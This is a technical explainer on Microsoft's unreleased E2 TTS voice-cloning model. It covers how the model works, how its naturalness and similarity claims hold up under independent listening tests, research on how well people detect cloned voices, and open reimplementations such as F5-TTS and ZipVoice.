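# E2 TTS: Microsoft's unreleased voice-cloning model and its open reimplementations

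## How E2 TTS turns text and a short voice sample into speech

E2 TTS, short for Embarrassingly Easy Text-to-Speech, reads text aloud in a voice copied from a few seconds of audio. This is called zero-shot text-to-speech, or voice cloning, which means generating speech in the voice of a speaker who is absent from the training data, using one short recording (the audio prompt) and no retraining. Eskimez, Wang and colleagues at Microsoft described the system in *E2 TTS* (June 2024), but the company has not released the trained model.

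Like many text-to-speech systems, E2 TTS first produces a mel spectrogram, a grid of numbers giving the sound energy in each frequency band for each short time step, or frame. A second model, the vocoder, then turns the grid into a sound wave. E2 TTS uses 100 bands and a frame every 10.7 milliseconds, so one second of speech takes up about 94 frames.

A sentence has far fewer characters than its speech has frames. One with 70 characters may last five seconds, or about 470 frames, and a text-to-speech system has to determine which frames belong to which letters. This matching is called alignment. It is hardest for non-autoregressive systems, which are fast but produce all frames together, so they can't track their position in the sentence as they go.

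VALL-E, an earlier Microsoft system, avoids the problem by generating speech in sequence. In *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) used an audio codec, which compresses sound into discrete codes. They trained a language model to predict the main code for each time step from the text and the preceding codes, while a second network fills in seven finer codes. The speech ends when the model produces a stop symbol, so the system doesn't need to predict its length. This approach is slower and somewhat less reliable, and Wang and colleagues observed words that came out unclear, missing or doubled. *RobustSpeechFlow* (2026) reports that such errors remain common in speech synthesis, especially in long or unusual texts.

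Voicebox, a non-autoregressive system from Meta, aligns text with speech explicitly. In *Voicebox*, Le, Vyas and colleagues (2023) processed the training data with a forced aligner, a speech recognition tool that marks when each phoneme (unit of sound) begins and ends. The network receives one phoneme label per frame, with each label repeated for as long as the sound lasts. A new sentence has no recording to align, so a separate duration model first predicts the length of every phoneme. *Taming Long-form Text-to-Speech* (2026) describes duration models and forced alignment as still standard in compact non-autoregressive systems.

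### Text padded to the length of the sound

Eskimez and colleagues kept the design of Voicebox's main network and threw out the alignment. Their text input is the plain transcript, character by character, followed by copies of a meaningless symbol, the filler token F, until the text is as long as the spectrogram. For M characters and T frames the input is

(c₁, c₂, …, c_M, F, F, …, F), with T − M fillers.

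The text must not have more characters than the audio has frames, but at 94 frames a second it almost never does. The system needs no pronunciation dictionary or text clean-up. Its vocabulary is the 399 characters and symbols that occur in the training transcripts, including capitals and punctuation.

The padding only makes the two lengths equal. In Voicebox, the label beside frame 300 identifies the sound in that frame, whereas in E2 TTS the symbol there is usually a filler and the matching letter is somewhere near the front. The network can still find that letter because it is a Transformer, a type of network in which every position can draw on every other. But it has to learn from examples how letters sound, how long each sound lasts and what the voice is like, all at once. Eskimez and colleagues therefore describe it as a joint model of three things that Voicebox keeps separate: the letter-to-phoneme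 converter, the duration model and the audio model.

An earlier system, E3 TTS, also learned without alignment, but *BARS* (2026) points out that its network could only generate outputs of a fixed length. E2 TTS doesn't have this restriction. Microsoft's project page lists only two modules for it, the Transformer and the vocoder.

### Learning by filling gaps

E2 TTS is trained by infilling, a task it also takes from Voicebox. During training, a stretch covering 70 to 100% of a recording's frames is hidden, and the network reconstructs it from the remaining audio and the full padded transcript. The network has to get the words from the transcript and the voice, pace and background noise from the remaining audio, so the training data need no labels for speaker or style.

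Voice cloning is the same task, with the audio prompt and the speech yet to be generated treated as a single recording whose second part is missing. The system joins the transcript of the prompt to the new text, pads the result, and has the network generate the missing audio.

A person can say the same sentence in many ways, so a gap of several seconds has no single correct filling. A network that predicted the missing part of the grid directly would tend to produce a blurred average of the possibilities. E2 TTS therefore uses flow matching, which trains a network to predict the direction in which random noise must move to become data.

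Each training step starts with a real spectrogram, x₁, and a grid of random noise of the same size, x₀. The program draws a number t between 0 and 1 and mixes the two:

x_t = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁

At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise and at t = 1 it is the real spectrogram. The network receives the mixture, the value of t, the visible frames and the padded text, and has to output the direction from noise to data, x₁ − x₀. The training loss is the squared distance between its output v and that target:

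‖v − (x₁ − x₀)‖²

For example, if the noise in one cell of the grid is −0.4, the real value is 0.8 and t is 0.25, the network receives −0.1 and should output 1.2.

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2024) write the objective this way in *F5-TTS* for their open reimplementation. The E2 TTS paper adds a small constant, σ_min, so the noise in the mixture shrinks to σ_min instead of zero, and the target becomes x₁ − (1 − σ_min)·x₀. Le and colleagues give 0.00001 as a typical value for such a constant, so the difference hardly matters in practice.

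### From noise to speech

To generate speech, the system starts from pure noise and follows the network's directions. It obtains a direction, moves the grid a small distance along it, obtains a new direction at the new place, and continues until t reaches 1. The procedure that plans these moves is the solver. In its simplest form each move is

new grid = old grid + (step in t) × v

A single large step from pure noise would not work, because many different recordings are still possible at that point and the network can only give an average direction toward all of them. The direction becomes specific only as the speech takes shape. Zhu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *ZipVoice*, measured the effect on a smaller model of the same family. The word error rate (WER), the percentage of words that a speech recogniser gets wrong in the generated speech, was 92% after one evaluation of the network,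 15% after two and 2.1% after four.

E2 TTS uses 32 evaluations. Its midpoint solver finds the direction halfway through each step, then takes the whole step in that direction. Each step uses two evaluations, for 16 steps in total.

Classifier-free guidance adds to the work. In 20% of the training examples, Eskimez and colleagues removed both the text and the visible audio, so that the same network also learned what speech looks like when it has nothing to go on. During generation the system computes two directions at every evaluation, one with the text and the prompt and one without. The difference between them is the influence of the text and the prompt, and guidance exaggerates it:

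guided v = v_with + α·(v_with − v_without)

The E2 TTS experiments set α to 1, so the system adds the full difference a second time. The resulting speech follows the requested words and voice more closely but varies somewhat less. Each evaluation now takes two passes through the network, so one utterance takes 64 passes.

### A worked example

Suppose the audio prompt lasts 3 seconds and its transcript has 40 characters. The new text has 70 characters, and the user asks for 5 seconds of new speech.

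1. Eight seconds at 10.7 milliseconds per frame make about 750 frames. The prompt fills the first 281 and the new speech will fill the other 469.
2. The two texts together have 110 characters, which leaves 750 − 110 = 640 filler tokens.
3. The network receives three layers of input, each 750 positions long: the prompt's frames followed by zeros, a grid of random noise, and the padded text. An extra position at the end carries the value of t.
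4. After 32 evaluations the noise has become a spectrogram of the whole eight seconds. The vocoder turns the new part into sound.

The example also shows that the network has to infer where each character's sound belongs. The first new character, at position 41, is paired with a frame less than half a second into the prompt, but its sound belongs at around frame 282. All 110 characters are paired with frames of the prompt, so the frames the network must generate are paired only with fillers.

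### Size and training data

The network has 335 million parameters in 24 layers, each with 16 attention heads. Extra connections link early layers directly to late ones. Its main training set was Libriheavy, 50,000 hours of English audiobooks read by 6,736 speakers. Training ran for 800,000 updates of 307,200 frames each, or about 55 minutes of audio per update. In total, the updates covered more than 14 times the length of the dataset.

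Eskimez and colleagues trained two more versions of E2 TTS. They started one from a network pretrained on 200,000 hours of untranscribed speech and trained the other on 200,000 hours of Microsoft's own data.

### Two variants: no transcript, and spelled-out sounds

The basic system needs a transcript of the audio prompt, which a user may not have, but the X1 variant does not. During training, X1's text input covers only the hidden part of the recording, so the network learns to copy the voice from the rest of the audio without a transcript of it. When X1 generates speech, its text input is just the new sentence and its fillers.

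This brings back the forced aligner, which the basic design did not need. Eskimez and colleagues ran one over the training data to find which words fall in the hidden part and to avoid cutting a word in half. They write that running speech recognition on each hidden stretch would also work but would take more resources. *Cross-Lingual F5-TTS* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) later used forced alignment for the same purpose, in a system that clones voices from languages absent from its training data. *Cross-Lingual F5-TTS 2* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) dropped the aligner because it made mistakes at word boundaries and needed more resources with each added language. Instead, an existing model generated an artificial prompt in the voice of each training recording, so the border between prompt and target was known from the start.

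The X2 variant lets a user control pronunciation by replacing any word with its phonemes in parentheses. During training, each word had a 15% chance of being replaced this way, with phonemes from a standard pronouncing dictionary. In one sentence on Microsoft's project page, "sake" becomes (S AA1 K EH0) and "sushi" becomes (S UW1 SH IY0), where the digits mark stress. The network processes the phonemes as ordinary characters, and only the parentheses distinguish them from spelling.

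Eskimez and colleagues tested both variants on audiobook sentences. They report WER and speaker similarity (SIM-o), which uses a speaker-recognition model to measure how close the generated voice is to the original recording. Higher SIM-o scores mean a closer match.

| Model | WER, trained from scratch | SIM-o, trained from scratch | WER, with pre-training | SIM-o, with pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
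| Basic E2 TTS | 2.0% | 0.675 | 1.9% | 0.708 |
| X1, no prompt transcript | 2.0% | 0.664 | 2.0% | 0.705 |
| X2, ordinary spelling | 2.0% | 0.679 | 1.9% | 0.708 |
| X2, 25% of words as phonemes | 2.0% | 0.678 | 2.0% | 0.708 |
| X2, 50% of words as phonemes | 2.1% | 0.679 | 2.1% | 0.707 |

Neither variant degrades the speech much. X1 loses a little similarity when trained from scratch and almost none after pre-training. The X2 test replaced random words in audiobook sentences with phonemes, and the results show that this does not disturb the speech. That is a narrower finding than Eskimez and colleagues' conclusion that users can specify the pronunciation of a new term without retraining. For foreign names such as Besiktas, the only evidence is the audio samples on the project page.

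### Where the design is exposed

E2 TTS has no phoneme durations, but it still needs a total duration before generation starts, and the paper leaves open how to choose it. For a fair comparison, Eskimez and colleagues set the total in their experiments with a duration model they trained, similar to Voicebox's. The published scores therefore depend partly on a component that the design is meant to do without. Chen and colleagues use a cruder rule, which assumes that the new text is spoken at the same number of characters per second as the prompt. In the worked example, this gives 3 × 70/40 = 5.25 seconds.

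Moderate errors in the total length do little harm. When Eskimez and colleagues changed the speaking rate to between 0.7 and 1.3 times normal, WER rose only moderately and similarity stayed high. Larger errors do more harm. In 2025 experiments by Liu and colleagues, a descendant of F5-TTS spoke English in voices taken from German, French, Hindi and Korean prompts. Its WER was 2.5% when it was given the true length of the speech, but 16.5% with a poor predictor that made the speech far too fast. The character-counting rule is also unreliable between languages, because the same number of letters can take very different times to say. Silence at either end of the prompt causes errors too, because it makes the speaker seem slower than they are, so the new speech comes out stretched.

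The boundary between the prompt's transcript and the new text is another weak point. The padded sequence has no marker between them, so the network has to infer from the sound of the prompt where its words end. Placing the boundary too early makes the output repeat some of the prompt's words, and placing it too late cuts off the beginning of the new text. Eskimez and colleagues expected long prompts to make this worse, but when they tested different lengths they found no clear link between length and WER, even at 10 seconds. Similarity improved markedly with longer prompts. These results are reassuring for audiobook English, the kind of speech the model trained on.

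The most serious of these weaknesses is that E2 TTS learns alignment slowly. Voicebox, which is given the alignment, already had a good WER after 10% of its training. E2 TTS needed far more updates to become intelligible, although it finished slightly ahead. Eskimez and colleagues suspect that it eventually learned a better mapping from letters to sounds than the one built into Voicebox's phonemes.

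Zhu and colleagues tested how much of the difficulty comes from the padding. Their ZipVoice spreads the text evenly over the frames. In the worked example, each of the 110 characters would appear six times in a row, with 90 fillers at the end. The first new character would then start at position 241 instead of 41, close to its proper place at 282. Real speech is never that even, but the network has much less to correct. Without the even spreading, ZipVoice's WER rose from 1.7% to about 20%. ZipVoice had 123 million parameters and 585 hours of training speech, compared with 335 million and 50,000 hours for E2 TTS, so the result is weak evidence of what filler tokens can achieve at Microsoft's scale. It does suggest that alignment would be the first problem for anyone rebuilding the system with less data.

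## How close the cloned voices came to real ones

Microsoft says E2 TTS has "human-level naturalness" and state-of-the-art intelligibility and voice similarity. It bases these claims on tests with English audiobooks, some scored by software and some by listeners.

### Microsoft's own tests

The recordings came from LibriSpeech-PC, a set of public-domain audiobooks whose transcripts keep punctuation and capitals. Eskimez and colleagues selected 1,132 clips of 4 to 10 seconds by 39 readers. For each clip, they gave E2 TTS the transcript and, as an audio prompt, the last three seconds of a randomly chosen recording by the same reader. They generated every clip three times from different random noise and averaged the WER and SIM-o scores. To compute SIM-o, a speaker-recognition model turns the prompt and the generated clip into two vectors of numbers. The score is the cosine of the angle between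 them, so identical vectors score 1.

The listening tests were much smaller. They used 39 clips, one per reader, and 12 native English speakers rated each. In one test, listeners compared the naturalness of the real and generated recordings side by side on a scale from −3 to 3, without knowing which was which. The average is the comparative mean opinion score (CMOS), and a negative value means that listeners preferred the real recording. In the other test, they rated how similar the generated clip was to the prompt, from 1 (not similar at all) to 5 (identical), which gives the similarity mean opinion score (SMOS).

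Eskimez and colleagues ran the same tests on two rival systems, NaturalSpeech 3 and Voicebox. NaturalSpeech 3 is an earlier non-autoregressive system trained on 60,000 hours of audiobooks. The Voicebox in the table is a copy they built themselves and trained on the same 50,000 hours as the basic E2 TTS.

| System | WER | SIM-o | CMOS | SMOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real speech | 2.0% | 0.695 | 0.00 | 3.91 |
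| NaturalSpeech 3 | 2.6% | 0.632 | −0.98 | 4.76 |
| Voicebox (Microsoft's copy) | 2.2% | 0.667 | −0.78 | 4.73 |
| E2 TTS, 50,000 hours | 2.0% | 0.675 | −0.14 | 4.66 |
| E2 TTS, 50,000 hours plus pre-training | 1.9% | 0.708 | −0.05 | 4.65 |
| E2 TTS, 200,000 hours of Microsoft's data | 1.9% | 0.707 | −0.18 | 4.64 |

### Human-level naturalness

The claim of human-level naturalness comes from the CMOS of −0.05. Listeners preferred E2 TTS in 33% of samples and the real recording in another 33%, and rated the rest as equal. That is nearly a tie, but the test was small, with 12 ratings for each of 39 clips, or 468 in total. Eskimez and colleagues give no margin of error for CMOS. If single ratings typically fell about one point from the average, the margin would be roughly 0.1 either way, enough to make the ranking of the three E2 TTS versions uncertain. The best version is also hard for outsiders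 to check, because Microsoft has not released the speech it used for pre-training. Without pre-training, the version trained on public data scored −0.14.

With the same training data and nearly the same network, E2 TTS scored −0.14 and Voicebox −0.78, a gap far too large to be noise. Eskimez and colleagues conclude that phoneme alignment was the main obstacle to natural-sounding speech. The result supports them, but the models also differed in their input. Voicebox used phonemes, while E2 TTS used ordinary spelling with punctuation and capitals, which may have helped it with pauses and emphasis.

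Listeners could easily hear this difference, but WER and SIM-o barely reflected it. In *TTSDS2*, Minixhofer, Klejch and Bell (2025) compared automatic scores with listeners' ratings for 20 text-to-speech systems on four kinds of speech, and found that WER is a poor guide to naturalness in general. The rank correlation between WER and the ratings was never stronger than −0.45, where −1 would mean that fewer word errors always went with better ratings. A flat or mechanical voice can still have a low WER if its words are clear.

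### Scores better than real speech

The pre-trained E2 TTS scored better than the real recordings on word error rate (WER), measured speaker similarity (SIM-o) and listener-rated speaker similarity (SMOS), but this doesn't mean that the cloned voices were better than the real ones.

The speech recogniser used to measure WER also makes mistakes on real speech. Chen and colleagues report that a nearly identical set of clips lasts two hours. In two hours of speech at an ordinary reading pace, the difference between 1.9% and 2.0% is about 20 words, and some of those may be the recogniser's own errors.

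For the real-speech similarity score, listeners compared two different recordings by the same reader. They gave these pairs only 3.91, which Eskimez and colleagues attribute to some readers changing their voice for different characters in a book. A clone imitates the prompt, including any character voice in it, so it can sound more like the prompt than another recording of the same reader does. All the systems in the listening test scored higher than real speech on similarity.

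The two similarity measures also give different results for the rivals. NaturalSpeech 3 scores well below E2 TTS on SIM-o, but listeners rated its likeness slightly higher, at 4.76 against 4.65. With margins of 0.06 to 0.08 on each score, the listeners' ratings are close to a tie, but they don't support E2 TTS's lead on SIM-o. In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) asked 1,290 listeners whether pairs of recordings came from the same person, then tested how well eleven speech models predicted the answers. The best model explained 61% of the variation that was not chance disagreement between listeners. SIM-o relies on a model of this general kind, so small differences in SIM-o may not reflect anything people hear.

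The three-second prompts probably lowered the similarity scores, because E2 TTS copies a voice better from a longer prompt. But the clean recordings may have raised them, since Microsoft cautions that likeness depends on the prompt's quality and background noise.

All these scores are for English read aloud. Microsoft published audio samples of emotional and conversational speech, but no ratings of them. For these samples, it used prompts in eight emotional styles and had its Copilot assistant write casual sentences full of "um" and "like".

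### The open reproduction on the same kind of test

Outsiders cannot run Microsoft's model, so the closest substitute for testing it is the version of E2 TTS that Chen and colleagues trained and released. Their version made more word errors than Microsoft reported for its own but copied voices about equally well. The table compares their version with Microsoft's version without pre-training.

| | Microsoft's E2 TTS | Open reproduction |
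|---|---|---|
| WER | 2.0% | 2.92%, or 2.66% with improved sampling |
| WER of real speech | 2.0% | 1.89% |
| SIM-o | 0.675 | 0.69, or 0.72 with improved sampling |
| Training data | 50,000 hours of audiobooks | about 95,000 hours of varied recordings |
| Languages | English | English and Chinese |
| Vocoder | based on BigVGAN | Vocos |
| Length of new speech | trained duration model | estimate from character counts |
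| Test clips | 1,132 | 1,127 |

The improved sampling needs no retraining. It moves more of the 32 evaluations to the early, noisy stage of generation, when the network determines where each word goes.

Both teams measured these word error rates with recognisers built on HuBERT, a speech model from Meta, so the choice of recogniser is unlikely to explain the gap. The training data may explain part of it, since Microsoft trained and tested on audiobooks, while the reproduction was trained on more varied speech in two languages. The vocoder also matters. Chen and colleagues' own F5-TTS had a WER about 0.3 points lower with a BigVGAN vocoder than with Vocos. A similar drop would bring the reproduction from 2.66% to about 2.4%, still above Microsoft's 2.0%.

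There are too many differences for the remaining gap to refute Microsoft's figure. Chen and colleagues still see a weakness in the design itself, mainly because of the reproduction's failures in Mandarin and on difficult sentences.

Their English listening test, which used volunteers' recordings from the public Common Voice collection, was more favourable. The reproduction's CMOS was 0.06, marginally above real speech, and its SMOS was 3.81, against 3.91 for real speech.

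### What independent listeners heard

Minixhofer and colleagues included the open E2 TTS weights in their comparison of 20 systems. They recruited 200 native English speakers in the UK and the US and assigned 50 to each kind of speech. Besides CMOS and SMOS, they collected mean opinion scores (MOS), in which listeners rate the naturalness of each clip from 1 to 5. Each cell gives the score for E2 TTS first and the score for real speech second.

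| Kind of speech | MOS | CMOS | SMOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean audiobooks | 3.44 / 3.72 | −0.02 / 0.00 | 4.45 / 4.29 |
| Noisy audiobooks | 3.00 / 3.35 | −0.21 / −0.10 | 4.29 / 4.45 |
| YouTube videos | 3.40 / 3.75 | −0.26 / −0.08 | 4.53 / 4.51 |
| Children talking to a virtual tutor | 3.82 / 3.96 | −0.42 / 0.18 | 4.19 / 4.24 |

The −0.02 score on clean audiobooks is the best independent support for Microsoft's claim, since it used different listeners and a model with different training data. However, its margin of error is about 0.2, and real recordings had a clearly higher MOS for the same kind of speech. E2 TTS also did worse in the side-by-side test as the speech became less like a clean audiobook, with by far the largest gap for children's voices.

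E2 TTS had the highest average MOS of the 20 systems across the four kinds, 3.41, compared with 3.70 for real speech. Its average SMOS of 4.37 equalled that of real speech. Two other open systems, Vevo and MaskGCT, had better average CMOS.

Of the 13 systems in the comparison that came with papers, seven had reported naturalness scores roughly equal to those of real speech or better. Varadhan, Thomas and colleagues (2025) tested such claims more directly in *The State Of TTS* by playing listeners one clip at a time and asking whether a human or a machine had produced it. The 135 American listeners heard F5-TTS, a close relative of E2 TTS, but not E2 TTS itself. With voices from LibriSpeech, the audiobook collection behind Microsoft's test, they judged F5-TTS to be human 47% of the time and real speech 71% of the time. Chen and colleagues had reported a higher CMOS for F5-TTS than for real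 speech, though on different recordings.

Varadhan and colleagues suggest two reasons why the methods give different results. In a side-by-side test, listeners may reward a clip for resembling the reference and overlook small digital flaws. Audiobook readers can also sound monotonous, which makes them easier to match. Listeners mistook almost three in ten genuine LibriSpeech recordings for machine output, which fits this explanation. Microsoft's test used side-by-side comparisons and audiobook speech, so its near-tie is weaker evidence that E2 TTS could pass for a person in conversation.

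### Telling a clone from a person

Commercial systems had largely closed the gap with real speech by 2025. When Varadhan and colleagues switched to expressive, conversational voices, listeners took ElevenLabs clones for human 70% of the time and PlayHT clones 71%, the same as real speech. The figure for F5-TTS was 50%.

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 speakers with ElevenLabs and played 300 listeners one clip at a time. The listeners correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, compared with 50% for guessing. They did better with longer clips and with unscripted speech, which suggests caution about tests such as Microsoft's, which use short passages from books.

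In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) found that listeners could barely tell cloned voices from real ones. They judged 58% of ElevenLabs clones to be human, compared with 62% of real voices. The conditions favoured the clones, because each was made from about four minutes of a person's speech and the researchers had removed breaths and background noise from all the clips.

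Lavan and colleagues also found that how real a voice sounds depends on the other voices listeners hear with it. Listeners who heard the same real recordings among less convincing synthetic voices called 81% of the real recordings human. Good clones therefore seem to make people doubt real speech, and percentages from different experiments are hard to compare.

To impersonate someone, a clone also has to sound like that particular person. In a second experiment by Barrington and colleagues, listeners judged a clone and its source to be the same speaker about 80% of the time, and they rarely confused two different people with similar voices. Tang and Groh's listeners were harder to convince, judging a clone and a real recording of its source to be different people in 41% of responses. But they also gave that answer in 31% of responses to two real recordings of one person, taken from different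 interviews or podcasts, so the clones did only about 10 percentage points worse than real recordings. Most of these listeners did not recognise the speaker, so the results are weaker evidence about clones of a friend or relative.

*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) reports that people's accuracy at spotting fake audio fell from 72.8% in a 2021 study to 68.7% in 2026, while detection software scored about 95% in both. Training seems to help little. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) reports modest gains from teaching people which cues to listen for. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026), brief training changed listeners' brain responses to fake speech but did not make them better at identifying it.

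## How outsiders rebuilt it, from e2-tts-pytorch to F5-TTS

Microsoft's paper gave enough detail for other people to build E2 TTS. On 9 July 2024, 13 days after the researchers submitted the paper, a developer known as lucidrains opened a public code repository called e2-tts-pytorch. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists seven contributors and an MIT licence, which permits almost any use, including in commercial products.

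The e2-tts-pytorch code differs from the paper in two ways. Microsoft's network joins the padded text to the audio once, at the input, while e2-tts-pytorch processes text and audio in separate streams of layers and feeds the text into the audio at every layer. An optional setting also stretches the text to the length of the audio, a method that a contributor named Manmay had tried successfully. Both changes concern aligning text with audio, the part of the task that E2 TTS learns most slowly, and later systems used similar ideas.

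Contributors reported four successful training runs. Lucas Newman had the first, Jing trained a model on English and Chinese, and Coice and Manmay reported the other two. The project's page has the celebratory line "Farewell alignment engineering" but no error rates, so the runs are evidence that the method worked outside Microsoft but don't show how well. The repository had code but no trained weights, so anyone who wanted to clone a voice still had to train a model first.

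### Why the reproduction failed in Mandarin

On 8 October 2024, Chen and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, the University of Cambridge and the carmaker Geely posted two trained models, a reproduction of E2 TTS and a redesign called F5-TTS. They say they redesigned the system because their reproduction learned slowly and did badly in Mandarin.

The F5-TTS researchers studied the problem on small models of about 155 million parameters, trained on 945 hours of Mandarin. After 800,000 updates, the word error rate (WER) was 9.63% for E2 TTS and 4.17% for F5-TTS. Throughout training, E2 TTS got more than half the words wrong in 7% of the test clips. If those clips were of ordinary length, they added at least 3.5 points to its average WER. Generating several versions of a clip and keeping the best did not solve the problem, so unlucky starting noise was not the cause.

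When Chen and colleagues gave E2 TTS the true length of the speech, its WER fell only to 9.48%, so a wrong length estimate was not the cause either. When they removed the audio prompt and supplied only text, its WER fell to 3.48% and the failures disappeared. F5-TTS also improved without a prompt, from 4.17% to 3.22%, which they attribute to more standard speech that is easier to recognise. The much larger improvement in E2 TTS suggests that it could pronounce the texts but often failed when it also had to copy a voice.

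The F5-TTS paper traces E2 TTS's weaknesses to the way it entangles text and sound. The network receives the characters already joined to frames of the audio prompt, so a prompt unlike the training recordings can disrupt how it processes the words as well as the voice.

### Separate layers for the text

F5-TTS keeps the characters and filler tokens but passes them through four ConvNeXt layers before combining them with the audio. ConvNeXt is a design from image recognition in which each position draws on its neighbours. After these layers, each character's representation includes information about the letters around it and its place in the sequence. For Chinese, the program first converts the characters to pinyin, their standard spelling in Latin letters.

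Chen and colleagues also replaced Microsoft's main network, a Transformer with long connections between early and late layers. They used a diffusion transformer, a design from image generation that has no such connections. The value of t, which marks the progress from noise to speech, now adjusts the scale and offset of the numbers inside every layer instead of taking up an extra position in the sequence.

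To find out which changes mattered, Chen and colleagues trained several variants on the same Mandarin data.

| Small Mandarin model | WER with audio prompt | WER from text alone | SIM-o with audio prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| F5-TTS | 4.17% | 3.22% | 0.54 |
| F5-TTS with a link from first to last layer | 5.17% | 3.35% | 0.53 |
| F5-TTS with ConvNeXt layers for audio too | 5.78% | 3.78% | 0.55 |
| E2 TTS | 9.63% | 3.48% | 0.53 |
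| E2 TTS with ConvNeXt layers for text | 18.10% | 3.06% | 0.49 |

The two main changes only worked together. A diffusion transformer without the ConvNeXt layers never learned to align text with speech, and adding those layers to E2 TTS nearly doubled its WER. If the main problem were that raw text was combined with the audio too early, processing the text first should have helped E2 TTS as well. It did help without a prompt, where this variant had the lowest WER of all, but with a prompt it had the highest. Entanglement doesn't explain why the same text layers help one network and harm the other.

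### Smaller steps at the start

Chen and colleagues also changed how the solver moves from noise to speech. Their method, Sway Sampling, is the improved sampling that lowered the WER of their E2 TTS reproduction, and it works on other flow-matching models too. It takes evenly spaced values u between 0 and 1 and converts each one to a value of t:

t = u + s·(cos(πu/2) − 1 + u)

The setting s controls the spacing. Zero leaves the steps even, and negative values crowd them towards the start. At s = −1, the default for F5-TTS, the formula becomes

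t = 1 − cos(πu/2)

Half of the steps then fall before t = 0.29. With 32 steps, the first covers about 0.001 of the distance from noise to speech and the last covers 0.049, whereas evenly spaced steps would each cover 0.031.

The early steps matter because they set the outline of the speech, while the later ones mostly add detail. Chen and colleagues showed this with a "leak and override" test. They mixed a faint copy of the audio prompt into the starting noise, at the strength it would have at t = 0.1, and requested a different sentence. With even steps, the model repeated the prompt's words, but with Sway Sampling it spoke the requested sentence. Likewise, when the noise held a faint trace of one speaker's voice and the audio prompt came from another speaker, the model used the second speaker's voice.

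### What changed at full size

The released models each have about 335 million parameters. Chen and colleagues trained them on 95,000 hours of speech from Emilia, a public dataset of recordings from the internet. In their main comparison on English audiobooks, F5-TTS had a WER of 2.42% and the reproduction of E2 TTS had 2.95%. The redesign made the output sound somewhat less like the speaker, with a SIM-o of 0.66 for F5-TTS against 0.69 for the reproduction.

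That comparison used Sway Sampling for F5-TTS but not for E2 TTS. A further experiment ran both models with and without Sway Sampling, using the same solver, so its effect can be separated from that of the network.

| Test speech and steps | WER, E2 TTS | WER, F5-TTS | SIM-o, E2 TTS | SIM-o, F5-TTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English audiobooks, even steps | 2.95% | 2.84% | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| English audiobooks, Sway Sampling | 2.84% | 2.41% | 0.72 | 0.66 |
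| English volunteers, even steps | 2.19% | 1.93% | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| English volunteers, Sway Sampling | 1.98% | 1.87% | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Mandarin, even steps | 1.97% | 1.93% | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Mandarin, Sway Sampling | 1.77% | 1.58% | 0.78 | 0.75 |

With even steps, the new network lowered WER by at most 0.3 points, compared with more than 5 points in the small Mandarin models. The full-size E2 TTS had twice as many parameters and was trained for longer on about 100 times as much speech, which seems to have overcome most of its difficulty with ordinary sentences. Chen and colleagues write that E2 TTS needs either fine-tuning or training on a tremendous scale, and object that most companies and individuals cannot easily afford this.

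Even at full size, E2 TTS did much worse than F5-TTS on difficult sentences. Chen and colleagues tested both models on 100 texts designed to confuse speech systems, many with long runs of repeated words. With Sway Sampling on both, WER was 8.58% for E2 TTS and 4.40% for F5-TTS. E2 TTS skipped 4.82% of the words and F5-TTS skipped 2.40%, and both rarely added any. Some of the remaining errors came from the recogniser, which transcribed "quokkas" as "Cocos".

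The loss of similarity may also matter less than it appears from SIM-o. Listeners rated F5-TTS slightly higher than E2 TTS for similarity in English (3.89 against 3.81 out of 5) and clearly higher in Mandarin (3.83 against 3.44). Again, only F5-TTS used Sway Sampling in this comparison.

### Speed and training cost

F5-TTS has a real-time factor of 0.15, so it generates ten seconds of speech in 1.5 seconds on an RTX 3090, a gaming graphics card. The reproduction of E2 TTS takes 6.8 seconds. Replacing the network cuts this to 5.3 seconds, then switching to a simpler solver cuts it to 3.1, and reducing the number of evaluations from 32 to 16 cuts it to 1.5. The last change raises WER only from 2.42% to 2.53%, because Sway Sampling keeps enough of the evaluations near the start.

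Training was more expensive, taking more than a week on eight A100 data-centre processors. This is within reach of a university laboratory or a small company, but not of most hobbyists.

Smaller versions need much less training. Chen and colleagues trained a 158-million-parameter F5-TTS on 585 hours of English audiobooks. Its word error rate was 29.5% after 100,000 updates, 4.6% after 200,000 and 2.2% after 500,000, about the same as for real speech. Training took around 40 hours on eight newer H100 chips. Speaker similarity reached only 0.60, so the model needed less data to learn to speak clearly than to copy many different voices.

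### Release, licence and later versions

Chen and colleagues published the code under the MIT licence, with a web interface, fine-tuning tools and weights for both models, so users could clone voices without training a model themselves. They call their E2 TTS the "closest reproduction" of the paper's design.

The F5-TTS team restricted the model's weights to non-commercial use six days after posting them. In a notice dated 14 October 2024 on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, the team explained that the new licence follows that of the Emilia dataset. The code kept its MIT licence, so a company can build a product on it but has to train its own weights on other data or obtain permission.

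An improved set of weights, F5-TTS version 1, followed in March 2025. In July, Chen and colleagues presented the paper in Vienna at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a leading language technology conference. By August 2026, GitHub users had starred (bookmarked) the F5-TTS repository 15,200 times. The e2-tts-pytorch repository had 462 stars in spring 2025.

### Faster and more accurate descendants

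Other groups soon built on F5-TTS or used it as a baseline for comparison. ZipVoice, by Zhu and colleagues at the electronics company Xiaomi, returned to stretching the text, which had been an option in e2-tts-pytorch. The team also tried F5-TTS's ConvNeXt layers in ZipVoice and found that they reduced errors less than stretching did.

ZipVoice, trained on Emilia, has about a third as many parameters as F5-TTS but had a lower WER on English audiobooks, 1.64% compared with 1.89%. Listeners also rated its speech as more natural, scoring it 0.17 relative to real speech, compared with −0.03 for F5-TTS.

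Zhu and colleagues then made a faster version by distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. The new model learns to cover in one step the distance that the original ZipVoice covers in two guided steps. It also learns to reproduce the effect of guidance, so it doesn't need a second pass through the network at each step. With four passes in total, it ran about 24 times as fast as F5-TTS on a GPU and 33 times as fast on a CPU. On a single CPU thread, it took about 12 seconds to generate ten seconds of speech, so cloning a voice no longer requires a graphics card.

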